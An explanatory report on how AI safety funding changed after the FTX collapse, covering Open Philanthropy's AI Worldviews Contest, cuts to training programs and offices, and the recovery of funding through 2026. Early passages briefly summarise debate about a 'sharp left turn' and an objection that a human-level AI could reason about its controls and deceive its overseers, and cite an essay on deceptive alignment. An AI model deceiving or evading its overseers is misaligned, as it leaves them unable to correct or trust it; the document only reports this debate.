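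The model is much better at ruling out very early dates than at distinguishing a 10% chance of AGI from a 20% chance. With no chance of AGI, it predicts a rate of 2.8%, which is 1.2 points too high. That error is twice the difference between the predictions for 10% and 20%, so the essay gave Beckstead little reason to move to his lower threshold. Some readers objected that everyone already knew investors were ignoring AGI. Matthew Barnett thought it was still useful to test the idea precisely, but he doubted the link to interest rates, because people who expected AI to bring longer lives or high returns might save more.

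The other first prize went to Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a scenario where an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many areas and the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this often point out that evolution took millions of years to produce the human brain, and that people then built a technological civilization in a tiny fraction of that time.

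Pope argued that this jump happened because people became able to teach their children what they had learned. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years. If teaching preserved even one part in 10,000 of that learning, culture would advance around 100,000 times faster than evolution.

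AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than running billions of steps of learning and then deleting the result. Pope therefore saw no huge store of wasted learning that an AI system could suddenly start using. He still thought progress could become very fast if AI systems did AI research or sought out their own training data. But he expected this to be less abrupt than the human case, and thought researchers could test the dangers on existing systems.

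A reader, Max H, objected that Pope had answered a weaker version of the argument. He said that a human-level system, even one developed gradually, can think about how people are controlling it and try to deceive them. Pope replied that he had considered systems at or above human level and explained why he thought the risks were manageable. The objection is serious because today's safety methods could fail on much more capable systems even if evolution is a bad comparison.

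It is hard to say how much of this work the prize money caused. The interest rate essay appeared in January 2023, after Open Philanthropy had promised a contest but before it announced the sums, and later became an academic paper. The clearest evidence comes from porby, a forum user who entered the Future Fund's contest in its first week. Porby had a part-time AI safety grant but wrote the entry in time otherwise meant for unrelated business, and was very unlikely to have written it without some financial incentive. Zach Stein-Perlman, another forum user, doubted that contests produce much good work that people would not have done anyway.

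### Should a funder judge its own critics?

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticized effective altruism, objected in March 2023 that Open Philanthropy's staff had strong and unusual views about AI, and that a contest they judged themselves would mostly confirm those views. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put one or two of its own people on the panel, fill the rest with outside experts, and allow at least six months for original research.

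Schukraft agreed that groupthink was a concern, and that judges might miss a good point if someone from another field made it in an unfamiliar way. Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because the contest was supposed to inform its own thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to say which entries did. Schukraft said he was also working on a separate project with people who disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk. Another commenter, David Mathers, thought this reply missed part of Thorstad's point, since Open Philanthropy could have promised to act on the judgment of a more varied group instead of its own.

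The results don't fit the simplest version of the criticism. Schukraft said the winning entries were more skeptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, and their titles show it. One second-prize essay was called *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. If anything, people who thought Open Philanthropy was not worried enough had more reason to complain. But the results don't rule out that the judges welcomed unfamiliar conclusions while preferring familiar styles of argument. Open Philanthropy could easily have guarded against this by letting a few outside judges, like the Future Fund's superforecasters, award one or two prizes.

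Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest, noted that five of the six winning essays were about risk and only one about when AGI would arrive. The rules had not promised an even split, but he would have liked to know beforehand whether the judges cared more about one question.

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity's survival, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. This award was outside the contest and larger than any prize in it. Open Philanthropy had already supported the institute, recommending $6.3 million for its future research in December 2022, but none of that was for the tournament.

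### How much of the prize Open Philanthropy replaced

Open Philanthropy's $225,000 was about 6% of the $3.5 million that the Future Fund might have paid in top prizes, but slightly more than the $195,000 minimum the Future Fund had promised. The minimum is a better measure of what entrants lost, because few of them could have expected to triple Beckstead's odds. The six winning essays did not come close to tripling the odds of Open Philanthropy's judges.

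The contest is the clearest public case of another funder taking over a Future Fund program. The program was unusually easy to take over because it was cheap, had a definite end, and produced answers that were useful for Open Philanthropy's own grants. Open Philanthropy also owed nothing to any particular entrant, so it could change the rules and cut the largest prize by 97%. A grantee with staff to pay could not absorb a cut like that, and had to meet Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar to get anything. The contest's $225,000 would have paid for nine grants of the LTFF's median size, and equals 1–2% of the estimated unpaid AI safety grants.

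Little of the prize money is known to have gone to people who had entered the original contest. Only one of the six winning essays, by Alex Bates, is on the EA Forum's list of Future Fund entries, though other winners may have started work for that prize without posting anything. Bates published his essay on October 18, 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* recorded his $25,000 award the following August.

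## Cuts to training programs, offices and events in 2023

The Lightcone offices in Berkeley closed in March 2023, the Atlas Fellowship shut down in November, and the organizers of AI Safety Camp worked without pay. Effective altruism conferences served fewer meals and paid for less travel. But the number of training places in AI safety probably rose, because the research mentorship program MATS doubled in size and AI Safety Camp admitted more people on a smaller budget.

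### Why field-building was easier to cut than research

Field-building covers the training, fellowships, events, offices and outreach that bring people into AI safety work. Its results are harder for a funder to predict than those of a half-finished study. A funder who pays for a student's summer course may wait years to see whether the student becomes a researcher, and may never learn whether the course made the difference.

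Even careful organizers had little evidence of their impact to show skeptical funders. MATS asked participants in its summer 2023 cohort what they would have done without the program, but only 17 of the 60 answered an optional question comparing that alternative with MATS, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*. All 17 thought they would have used their time less well, but people who enjoyed a program are more likely to fill in its surveys. MATS planned to look at participants' careers 6 to 12 months later. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) mostly counted attendance and the new contacts people made at its conferences. In a comment on CEA's *How much do EAGs cost (and why)?* (2023), a member of the events team said they had no particular measure of career changes per dollar.

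Training is also worth less when there is less money to employ the people who finish it. If a program spends $35,000 per participant, about what MATS spends, and half of the participants later find paid work in AI safety, each new researcher costs $70,000 to train. If a lack of salary funding reduces that share to a quarter, the cost rises to $140,000, even if the teaching is just as good. MATS listed a shortage of jobs and funding for its alumni among its main risks, and many alumni applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was also short of money.

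Open Philanthropy's view that each remaining dollar does more good after a funder disappears could be true of the field as a whole but false of training, which depends on someone else paying trainees' salaries later.

There is also a good argument against cutting training first. A field that stops training people when money is short will have fewer to hire when the money comes back. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks, and that hiring was hard partly because few people had professional experience in such a neglected area.

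The organizers' statements make it possible to separate three causes, at least roughly:

| Program | What changed | Lost FTX money | Open Philanthropy's higher bar | Organizers' own doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone offices | Closed | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason | Main reason |
| Atlas Fellowship | Closed | Likely factor | Unclear, since Open Philanthropy kept funding it | Stated reason |
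| AI Safety Camp | Organizers went unpaid | Main cause | Open Philanthropy turned it down, reason unclear | None about its value |
| EA Global | Cheaper conferences | Stated reason | Likely factor | Few |
| CEA's retreat grants | Ended | Stated reason | Stated reason | Retreats looked less cost-effective |
| Wytham Abbey | Funder asked for a sale | Indirect | Main reason | The funder's, about reputation |
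| MATS | Grew less than it could have | Unclear | Unclear | None |

### The Lightcone offices

Lightcone Infrastructure opened its Berkeley offices in August 2021 for people working on human extinction risks and related causes. About 500 to 600 people used the offices, and more than 100 had more or less permanent access. Lightcone put the monthly cost at $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors. Including about $75,000 a year in staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year.

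Lightcone's office rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be. Lightcone had started in a WeWork, a shared office building, to test whether anyone wanted the space, and stayed to keep the option of leaving within two months. That flexibility cost around $23,000 a month.

Lightcone announced on January 26, 2023, that it would close its offices, with March 24 as the last day. Three organizations had their main office there, including AI Impacts, which had also lost its Future Fund grant. Before the announcement, Ben Pace of Lightcone interviewed the three organizations' leaders and 13 other office users about how the closure would affect them.

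Neither Pace nor Lightcone's director, Oliver Habryka, gave a shortage of money as the reason. Habryka had thought the offices were valuable because he trusted that the community around them was broadly on track to solve important problems, but he had lost that trust. He feared that much AI safety work was speeding up the development of dangerous AI by making AI products more commercially attractive and getting more people excited about building powerful systems. He had written down most of these worries in October 2022, before FTX failed, but the collapse gave his loss of trust "a substantial boost."

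Pace had doubts about the offices themselves. He had hoped that people would help one another grow, but saw few new collaborations between people who didn't already know each other. Lightcone had also chosen whom to invite partly by their standing in the community, including whether they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace thought this let in many people who were mainly looking for an interesting, well-paid job.

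A shortage of money may still have made the decision easier. Habryka's *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* lists Lightcone's main funders as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and, in 2022, the Future Fund. By June 2023 Lightcone was publicly seeking funding. But the October list makes it hard to dismiss Habryka's stated reasons as a cover for a budget cut, so FTX's fraud did more damage here than the loss of its money.

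Lightcone had planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel it bought with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn. Instead, it renovated the hotel as a venue called Lighthaven. According to Lightcone's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, the site has seven buildings and typically costs $100 to $250 per person per day. Only 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff, work there permanently. A member of the team later said that charging for things made the social incentives "a lot less weird and sycophantic" than giving them away.

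### The Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship was a summer program that taught talented high school students reasoning skills and introduced them to global problems, so AI safety was only part of its purpose. By July 2022 it had received $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, though it is unclear how much of the Future Fund's money had arrived by November. In 2022 it ran five 11-day programs, four in Berkeley and one in Britain, for 106 students in total, according to Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*.

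Open Philanthropy kept funding Atlas after the collapse. It supported the fellowship in December 2022, while most of its new longtermist grants were on hold, and gave $2 million more in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)*. The December support was probably a $1.8 million grant that Open Philanthropy lists. The two grants would have replaced about three-quarters of the Future Fund's $5 million.

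Atlas announced in November 2023 that it was closing. Its organizers said that the funding landscape had changed, that the programs had been less effective than they expected, and that some staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety directly.

The timing suggests that money was not enough to keep Atlas going. Its largest remaining funder had renewed its support seven months earlier, under the new funding bar. The organizers could perhaps have raised enough for a smaller program, but they had less reason to try once they doubted the results. If the staff who wanted AI safety careers found them, at least some of the talent stayed in the field.

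### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp suffered a much more direct loss. Its participants work in small teams on a research project for about three months, mostly online and alongside a job or degree. The Future Fund had awarded the camp $290,000. After the bankruptcy, the camp set aside $255,000 of FTX money in case the estate demanded it back, as its organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, wrote in *Funding case AI Safety Camp*.

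In June 2023 the camp froze a year of salary for its three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 left from SFF, but could spend it only on stipends for participants. They warned that they would put the camp on hold indefinitely unless donors paid for a tenth edition, and gave two sample budgets:

| | Budget version | Normal version |
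|---|---|---|
| Organizers' salaries | $56,000 (2 people, 4 months) | $126,000 (3 people, 6 months) |
| Participants' stipends | None | $185,000 |
| Software and other costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

The frozen $255,000 would have covered the budget version more than four times over.

Early in 2023 the camp sent Open Philanthropy a short application for funding to replace the FTX money, and Open Philanthropy rejected it. Ellen had heard of at least one other field-building group that was also rejected. He thought the camp fitted none of Open Philanthropy's programs because it had no university backing and did not select heavily for promising young people. He also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had hurt the application. An evaluator for SFF and the LTFF told the camp he was too busy to assess it properly and guessed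 that most of its projects would not interest him much.

Readers disagreed about whether the funders were right. One commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* saw a more than 30% chance that they had a good reason, arguing that MATS was now more prestigious and attracted stronger people. A former participant thought the camp had less impact than MATS but cost perhaps one-fiftieth as much. Linsefors replied that MATS could take only a few mentors and students, leaving hundreds of other people worth mentoring.

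The camp expected about 160 people in a normal edition, at roughly $2,000 each. MATS spent about $35,000 per participant before counting staff time, or 18 times as much. Counting only money, a camp participant would need just one-eighteenth of a MATS participant's chance of becoming a good researcher for the camp to be equally good value. At least five former participants worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, including both of its co-founders. Some of them might have entered the field anyway, but one said they probably would not have done so without the camp.

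Donors funded the tenth AI Safety Camp, but only on a tight budget. The camp later raised money for an eleventh edition, as *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* shows. It survived largely because its organizers gave up a year's pay, and funders cannot assume they would do so again.

### Conferences and university groups

EA Global is CEA's series of large conferences for people in effective altruism, many of whom work on AI safety or are considering it. In 2022 and 2023, each conference cost between $2 million and $3.6 million, or about $1,500 to $2,500 per person. The most expensive was in San Francisco in 2022. These figures exclude staff and other indirect costs, which would add about 25%.

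While money was plentiful, CEA offered to pay for travel to any of its conferences for anyone it accepted, served up to six meals, and began paying its volunteers. Late in 2022 it warned that all of this was likely to change. It cited the FTX collapse, the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets, and the growth of the community, which gave funders more alternatives.

The cuts took time because CEA had booked most of its 2023 venues before FTX failed. It cut meals to about three, recorded fewer talks, tightened travel grants and looked for cheaper venues. It also planned to raise the standard ticket price from about $200 to perhaps $500 and cut the cost of each place from $1,500 to $1,000. It expected to spend $550,000 on three meals and a few snacks at the Boston conference, and estimated that serving every meal would cost about $1 million.

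A commenter named Buck thought that cutting dinner was a mistake. He guessed that a $30 dinner saved each person about 20 minutes, since they otherwise had to go out and find food. That works out to $90 per extra hour of conference time. If the conference cost $2,000 per person and provided 20 useful hours, each hour cost $100, so dinner was slightly better value than the conference.

But dinner at an Oakland hotel CEA had used cost about $80 per person. By Buck's method that comes to $240 an hour, so CEA was probably right to cut it. When CEA cut dinner at the 2023 Bay Area conference, most people left at about 6 p.m. and did not return, but they reported about as many new contacts as at earlier events.

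The savings were moderate. The average cost per person fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024, and every EA Global in 2024 cost less than $1.5 million, according to CEA (2024).

CEA (2023) reported that CEA as a whole spent $4.8 million to $5.8 million less in 2023 than in 2022. It had budgeted $31.4 million but was spending about 20% less than that. At that pace, it would have spent around $25 million in 2023, 16–19% less than in 2022. That was still more than three times the $6.9 million it spent in 2021, when it held one in-person EA Global, compared with three in 2023.

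The effect on university groups, which introduce students to effective altruism or AI safety, is harder to measure because there seems to be no public count of groups that lost funding or closed. CEA budgeted about $1.3 million for these groups in 2023, compared with $9.5 million for EA Global. It ended its community retreat grants, which had paid for a student retreat on AI governance. CEA had found retreats less cost-effective than its smaller regional conferences, and with less money after the FTX bankruptcy, it could no longer justify paying for both. Open Philanthropy was still funding university groups in 2023.

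### Wytham Abbey

Effective Ventures, CEA's legal home, bought Wytham Abbey in Oxford with a grant from Open Philanthropy. The building was meant to host workshops, retreats and conferences so that organizers would not have to rent private venues. Effective Ventures proposed the purchase when FTX was promising huge sums to the same community and Open Philanthropy's funding bar was lower.

Because the building was such a large asset, the two organizations agreed in advance that Open Philanthropy would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective enough. The community used it for events, but Open Philanthropy later raised its standard for cost-effectiveness and asked for the sale shortly before Berger described the case in March 2024.

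No FTX money paid for the Abbey, so its owner lost no grant when FTX failed. But the purchase had seemed reasonable partly because of the money expected from FTX, and that money was no longer coming. Berger did not think this alone made the grant a mistake, since a funder that had made no such grants would have been spending too cautiously before the collapse.

He did regret not objecting at the time, when he was co-chief executive. He had thought that the purchase posed no great risk to Open Philanthropy and that it was not his place to stop it. He had not foreseen that people would mock the building as an "effective altruist castle," or that this would harm uninvolved people and organizations. The reputational damage would have been a reason for caution even if FTX had survived.

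Selling a building recovers some of the money spent on it, while canceling a training course saves only the cost of that course and recovers nothing spent on earlier ones. Effective Ventures could therefore compare the value of future events at the Abbey with what the sale money would buy. It would keep that money for its operating costs and other projects, so the sale would not add to Open Philanthropy's funds for AI safety.

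### MATS and the change in training places

MATS was the clearest case of growth. Early cohorts had 30 participants and 5 mentors. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 participants and 15 mentors, and the winter 2023-24 cohort had 63 participants and 20 mentors, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

MATS could have grown faster with more money. Rocket and colleagues wrote that a funding shortage limited the number of places in the summer of 2023, so MATS rationed them among mentors. It received 461 applications and accepted 69 people for initial training, 60 of whom went on to the main research phase. Extra money would not have filled every place, because mentors' time was also scarce and one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the standard.

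Open Philanthropy remained a major supporter. In April 2023 it gave $245,000 for a London extension of an earlier cohort, in a grant listed as *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*. It later gave $732,631 for the winter program, enough for about 21 of the 63 participants at $35,000 each.

Smaller donors on the funding website Manifund paid for another 8.5 winter places at about $22,400 each. Without those places, the winter cohort would have had about 54 people, fewer than in the summer. MATS also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour and attributed the change to feedback from alumni. Over eight weeks of full-time work, the cut saves $3,200 a person, or about $200,000 for the cohort, enough for nine more places at the same price.

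The available counts show how the mix of places changed:

| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | About 31 people per edition, on average | About 150 in the ninth edition |
| MATS | 30 per cohort | 60, then 63 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 106 students in 2022 | None after it closed |
| Lightcone offices | Over 100 people with regular access | 10–20 at Lighthaven |

MATS ran two cohorts a year, so it added about 60 places annually. The camp's ninth edition had about 120 more places than its earlier average, while the end of Atlas removed about 106. The net gain was around 75 training places a year, not counting offices or conferences.

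The camp was much less intensive than MATS, and its ninth edition had no paid organizers to support its teams. It received about 220 team applications each year from 2022 to 2024, so it seems to have grown mainly by accepting a larger share of them. MATS was turning away far more people, with 1,220 applicants for the summer of 2024 and an expected acceptance rate of 3–5%.

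## How fast funding recovered

Philanthropic funding for AI safety fell in 2023, passed its 2022 level in 2024, and was many times larger by 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. But the small grants that individuals depend on recovered much more slowly than the total, and the recovery came too late for plans that people had already given up.

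Recovery can mean at least three things:

- Funders give as much in a year as they did in 2022.
- Funders give as much as they would have if funding had kept growing at its earlier pace.
- Grantees have as much money as they were planning on before FTX failed.

Recovery is easiest to measure against the 2022 funding level. Measuring it against the earlier trend is harder, because the target rises every year and the earlier growth rate is open to dispute. Measuring it against grantees' plans is harder still, because many people were counting on money that the Future Fund had never promised.

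### Funding from 2021 to 2024

Funders define AI safety differently and have changed their definitions over time. To allow comparison across years, the estimates below cover only Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety (research on AI systems rather than policy or training) and AI grants from three other funders.

| Funder | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety only | Under $25M | $25M | $31M | $46M |
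| Future Fund awards | None | $32M | None | None |
| SFF | $9M | $9M | $30M | $35M |
| LTFF | Unknown | $8M | $4M | $5M |
| Total | Unknown | $74M | $65M | $86M |

The Open Philanthropy figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Cotra, who ran its technical safety grants. In October 2023, she estimated that it had recommended about $25 million in 2022 and that she had recommended a similar amount so far in 2023. At that pace, the 2023 total would be about $31 million. She said both years' totals were considerably higher than those of the several years before, so the 2021 total was probably under $25 million. The 2024 figure is from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

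Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists SFF's totals across all causes as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026, out of about $216 million since 2019. That leaves about $43 million for 2019 to 2022, or about $11 million a year. AI received 86% of SFF's money in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, and the table applies that share to every year except 2023. The table's 2023 figure of $30 million is McAleese's estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and includes Lightspeed Grants.

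The LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022 across all causes. McAleese estimated that about two-thirds of its 2023 grants were for AI safety, and applying that share to 2022 gives $8 million. This may be too high, because McAleese put the LTFF's AI grants over its entire history at only about $10 million. The 2024 figure reflects the LTFF's planned spending.

Total funding fell by only $9 million in 2023, despite the loss of the Future Fund's $32 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $21 million more than the year before, which replaced roughly two-thirds of the Future Fund's money. But SFF's median AI safety grant was four times as large as that of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and SFF mostly supported organizations, so its money was little help to students who had lost stipends.

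The $32 million is also the amount the Future Fund awarded, which may be more than it paid. If $10 million to $21 million went unpaid, the fund paid out $11 million to $22 million, and the 2022 total drops to between $53 million and $64 million. By that measure, funders had just about made up the loss in 2023.

SFF's 2022 figure is the least reliable in the table because it is a four-year average. If SFF gave AI safety $20 million that year, the 2022 total would be $85 million, only $1 million less than the 2024 total.

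Using 2021 as the starting point would be even harder. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million that year. McAleese left the donation out of the yearly totals because it would have been many times larger than everything else combined.

### Why Open Philanthropy's totals disagree

McAleese put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $46 million for 2023, while the pace of grantmaking Cotra described implies about $31 million. The two estimates are compatible because McAleese counted more kinds of work. McAleese's 2023 list includes $6.9 million to Epoch, which studies trends in AI, and $245,000 for the mentorship program MATS. Together, these grants account for about half of the $15 million difference. Cotra noted that Open Philanthropy's field-building team also funded some technical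 work, mainly to help people learn new skills.

Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose by about half from 2023 to 2024. McAleese's $46 million can't be used to measure that increase, because it isn't comparable with Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024. Coefficient's figure for technical safety is also $46 million, which would wrongly suggest that spending stayed flat. Its broadest total, $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building, would wrongly suggest that spending more than tripled.

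### How multi-year grants distort a single year

Grant databases usually record the whole of a grant in the year the funder awards it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. If CHAI spends the money evenly, it has $2.2 million a year:

| Way of counting | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
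|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of award | $11M | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spread evenly | $2.2M | $2.2M | $2.2M | $2.2M | $2.2M |

When grants are counted by year of award, CHAI appears to have lost $11 million in 2022, though it could have spent as much that year as the year before. McAleese found that the field's funding had grown by about $13 million a year on average, so a single grant of that size can hide most of a year's growth.

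The 2024 total would still exceed the 2022 total if all of Open Philanthropy's technical grants were spread over two years. With half the money spent in each year, its 2024 figure would be half of $31 million plus half of $46 million, or about $39 million. The total for 2024 would then be $79 million, compared with $74 million for 2022.

### Why spending did not rise faster

In March 2024, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, but only if it could find enough projects above its new funding bar. Its spending in this area had not increased much in 2023, when it had mainly been recruiting people who could make grants later.

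It badly needed more program staff because its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff had only doubled. The average staff member was therefore responsible for more than three and a half times as much money.

The staff shortage was worst in technical AI safety. Until October 2023, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on it, while the biosecurity and AI governance teams had five people each and the field-building team had eight. Cotra had not had time to open an application form or get to know academics who might move into safety research. She thought that with more staff her program's giving could "pretty readily double or more."

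A reader asked Cotra why she had not hired anyone six months or a year earlier. She replied that she had started a private hiring round shortly after finishing most of the FTX emergency applications in January 2023, and that it led to her first hire, Max Nadeau, who joined in October. Filling one post therefore took most of the year.

A lack of staff cannot fully explain how much Open Philanthropy gave. Cotra pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given less to technical safety in earlier years, when more of its staff worked on the area. A single large grant to a well-known group can make up much of a year's total, as the $10.7 million for Redwood Research did in 2022. A shortage of grantmakers hurts small and new groups more, because someone has to examine each one separately.

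The team grew slowly in 2024 too. Cotra decided to focus on tracking AI progress, and Open Philanthropy failed to find a senior outsider with technical experience to replace her, so Peter Favaloro, who already worked there, took over late in the year. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called the year's spending on technical safety "too slow." He blamed the trouble with hiring and Open Philanthropy's disappointment with its earlier technical grants. He thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that better AI models were making this research more useful.

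A shortage of good projects may also have held spending back. Favaloro agreed that his program had lacked grantmakers, but when his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to fund. If good projects were scarce, hiring more people in 2023 would have achieved less than Cotra hoped. McAleese suspected that experienced leaders were scarcest, since hundreds of people applied to MATS but few could have mentored them or started a similar program.

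Later grantmaking supports Cotra's view. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy published a detailed call for technical safety proposals, through which it planned to give at least $40 million. It simplified its approval process for the call, and its technical safety funding that year totaled $157 million across more than 200 grants. Many groups evidently had ideas worth funding and applied when invited. This doesn't prove that the same projects were available in 2023, because according to Coefficient Giving, more capable AI models had by 2025 made it easier to study safety problems through experiments.

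### Government and company money in 2023

Governments and AI companies announced large sums for AI safety in the year after the collapse, when the release of ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger political issue. McAleese listed four new sources:

| Source | Amount | Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government's Foundation Model Taskforce | £100M | Announced April 2023 | Mainly the taskforce itself |
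| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | $20M over two years | First deadline May 2023 | US universities and nonprofits |
| Frontier Model Forum | $10M | Announced October 2023 | Researchers who test AI models |
| OpenAI | $10M | Announced December 2023 | Academic labs, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals |

The British money was by far the largest sum, at roughly $125 million, but it paid for a new government body to work on AI risk, regulation and international coordination. A former Future Fund grantee could have applied for a job there, but that would not have replaced a lost research grant.

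The NSF program suited professors such as Lionel Levine, whose alignment group at Cornell had received a Future Fund award. It covered topics such as making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and understanding how they reach their answers. US nonprofits outside universities could apply too, but independent researchers would have needed an institution to apply for them. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the program's $20 million, so only $15 million was new to the field.

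The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its fund was meant for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and other model evaluations. The fund probably helped few people in 2023. The version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on the forum LessWrong describes a $10 million fund from that year, apparently this one, that gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025.

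OpenAI's grants were the best match for the people whom the Future Fund's regrantors had supported. Independent researchers such as David Xu could have applied, as could Claudia Shi, the Columbia PhD student who was going to pay research assistants. But OpenAI announced the grants 13 months after the bankruptcy, and it wanted work on particular problems, such as how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

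None of the four was designed to pay for general training programs, shared offices or conferences. AI Safety Camp, for example, could not easily have used any of them to replace its frozen $255,000.

AI companies spent more on their own safety teams than on grants to outsiders. McAleese estimated the value of this in-house work at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate multiplies the number of safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, by about twice their salaries. The Future Fund's AI safety awards also totaled $32 million, but a former grantee could benefit from the companies' spending only by getting hired.

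Adding this money to the philanthropic total would make the recovery look much faster. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Britain's £100 million alone was more than the $65 million estimated above for philanthropic funders that year, though the government did not plan to spend it all in 2023. The shock was therefore short for the field as a whole, but most individuals and small nonprofits that had lost Future Fund grants still depended on the same few philanthropists.

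### The surge in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving has grown much faster than Berger's plan required:

| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | Over $150M by September |

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the two programs together roughly doubled in 2025, the year after Berger set the goal. It also reports that Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

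In March 2026, Berger, one of Coefficient's leaders, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because creating new organizations takes a lot of staff time at first. But six months later, Coefficient was on track to almost triple that giving.

Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That is five times what the Future Fund awarded to AI safety in total, and at least seven times the estimated amount the fund left unpaid.

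Coefficient also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch. Like the CHAI grant, these multi-year grants inflate the total for a single year. They add about $138 million to the 2026 total but give the two groups only about $58 million a year combined. Even if Coefficient's total falls in 2027, its grantees may still be spending more than before.

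Coefficient Giving said it was moving faster mainly because its leaders thought AI could transform society within a few years and expected a wave of new donors. They wanted organizations to start growing before that money arrived. They also shortened the approval process, so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

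Staff time was still the main limit on funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) argues that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker than planned, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

Other funders were growing too. Manifund compiled estimates for 13 of them as of November 1, 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
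| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100M |
| SFF | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Six smaller funders | $32M | $93M |
| Total | $566M | $1.85B |

The totals count some money twice because several of these funders give to one another. They also include forecasts as well as grants. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing at least $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it had not published a list of them.

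Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because Manifund counted everything in two public grant lists, one of which covers other catastrophic risks. But those lists leave out some very large AI grants, including the one to Resolution. In March 2025, Berger warned that the public database was becoming a less accurate guide, mainly because it left out money from donors other than Good Ventures.

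Most of SFF's increase in 2026 came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder and contributed $29 million. Jaan Tallinn contributed about $34 million to the main round, close to SFF's total for the year before.

Coefficient expects most of the new donors to be people who have become rich from AI. In September 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported Berger's projection that these donors would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). The $40 billion is for all causes and is only expected, as were the billions that Open Philanthropy once anticipated from the Future Fund. Chen also asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on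 a draft cited an estimate of 10% and thought the true figure might be higher.

### When funding recovered

On the narrow measure, 2024 is the best estimate for when funding returned to its 2022 level. The date could be 2023 if only the grants the Future Fund paid are counted, or 2025 if SFF gave much more in 2022 than the average suggests.

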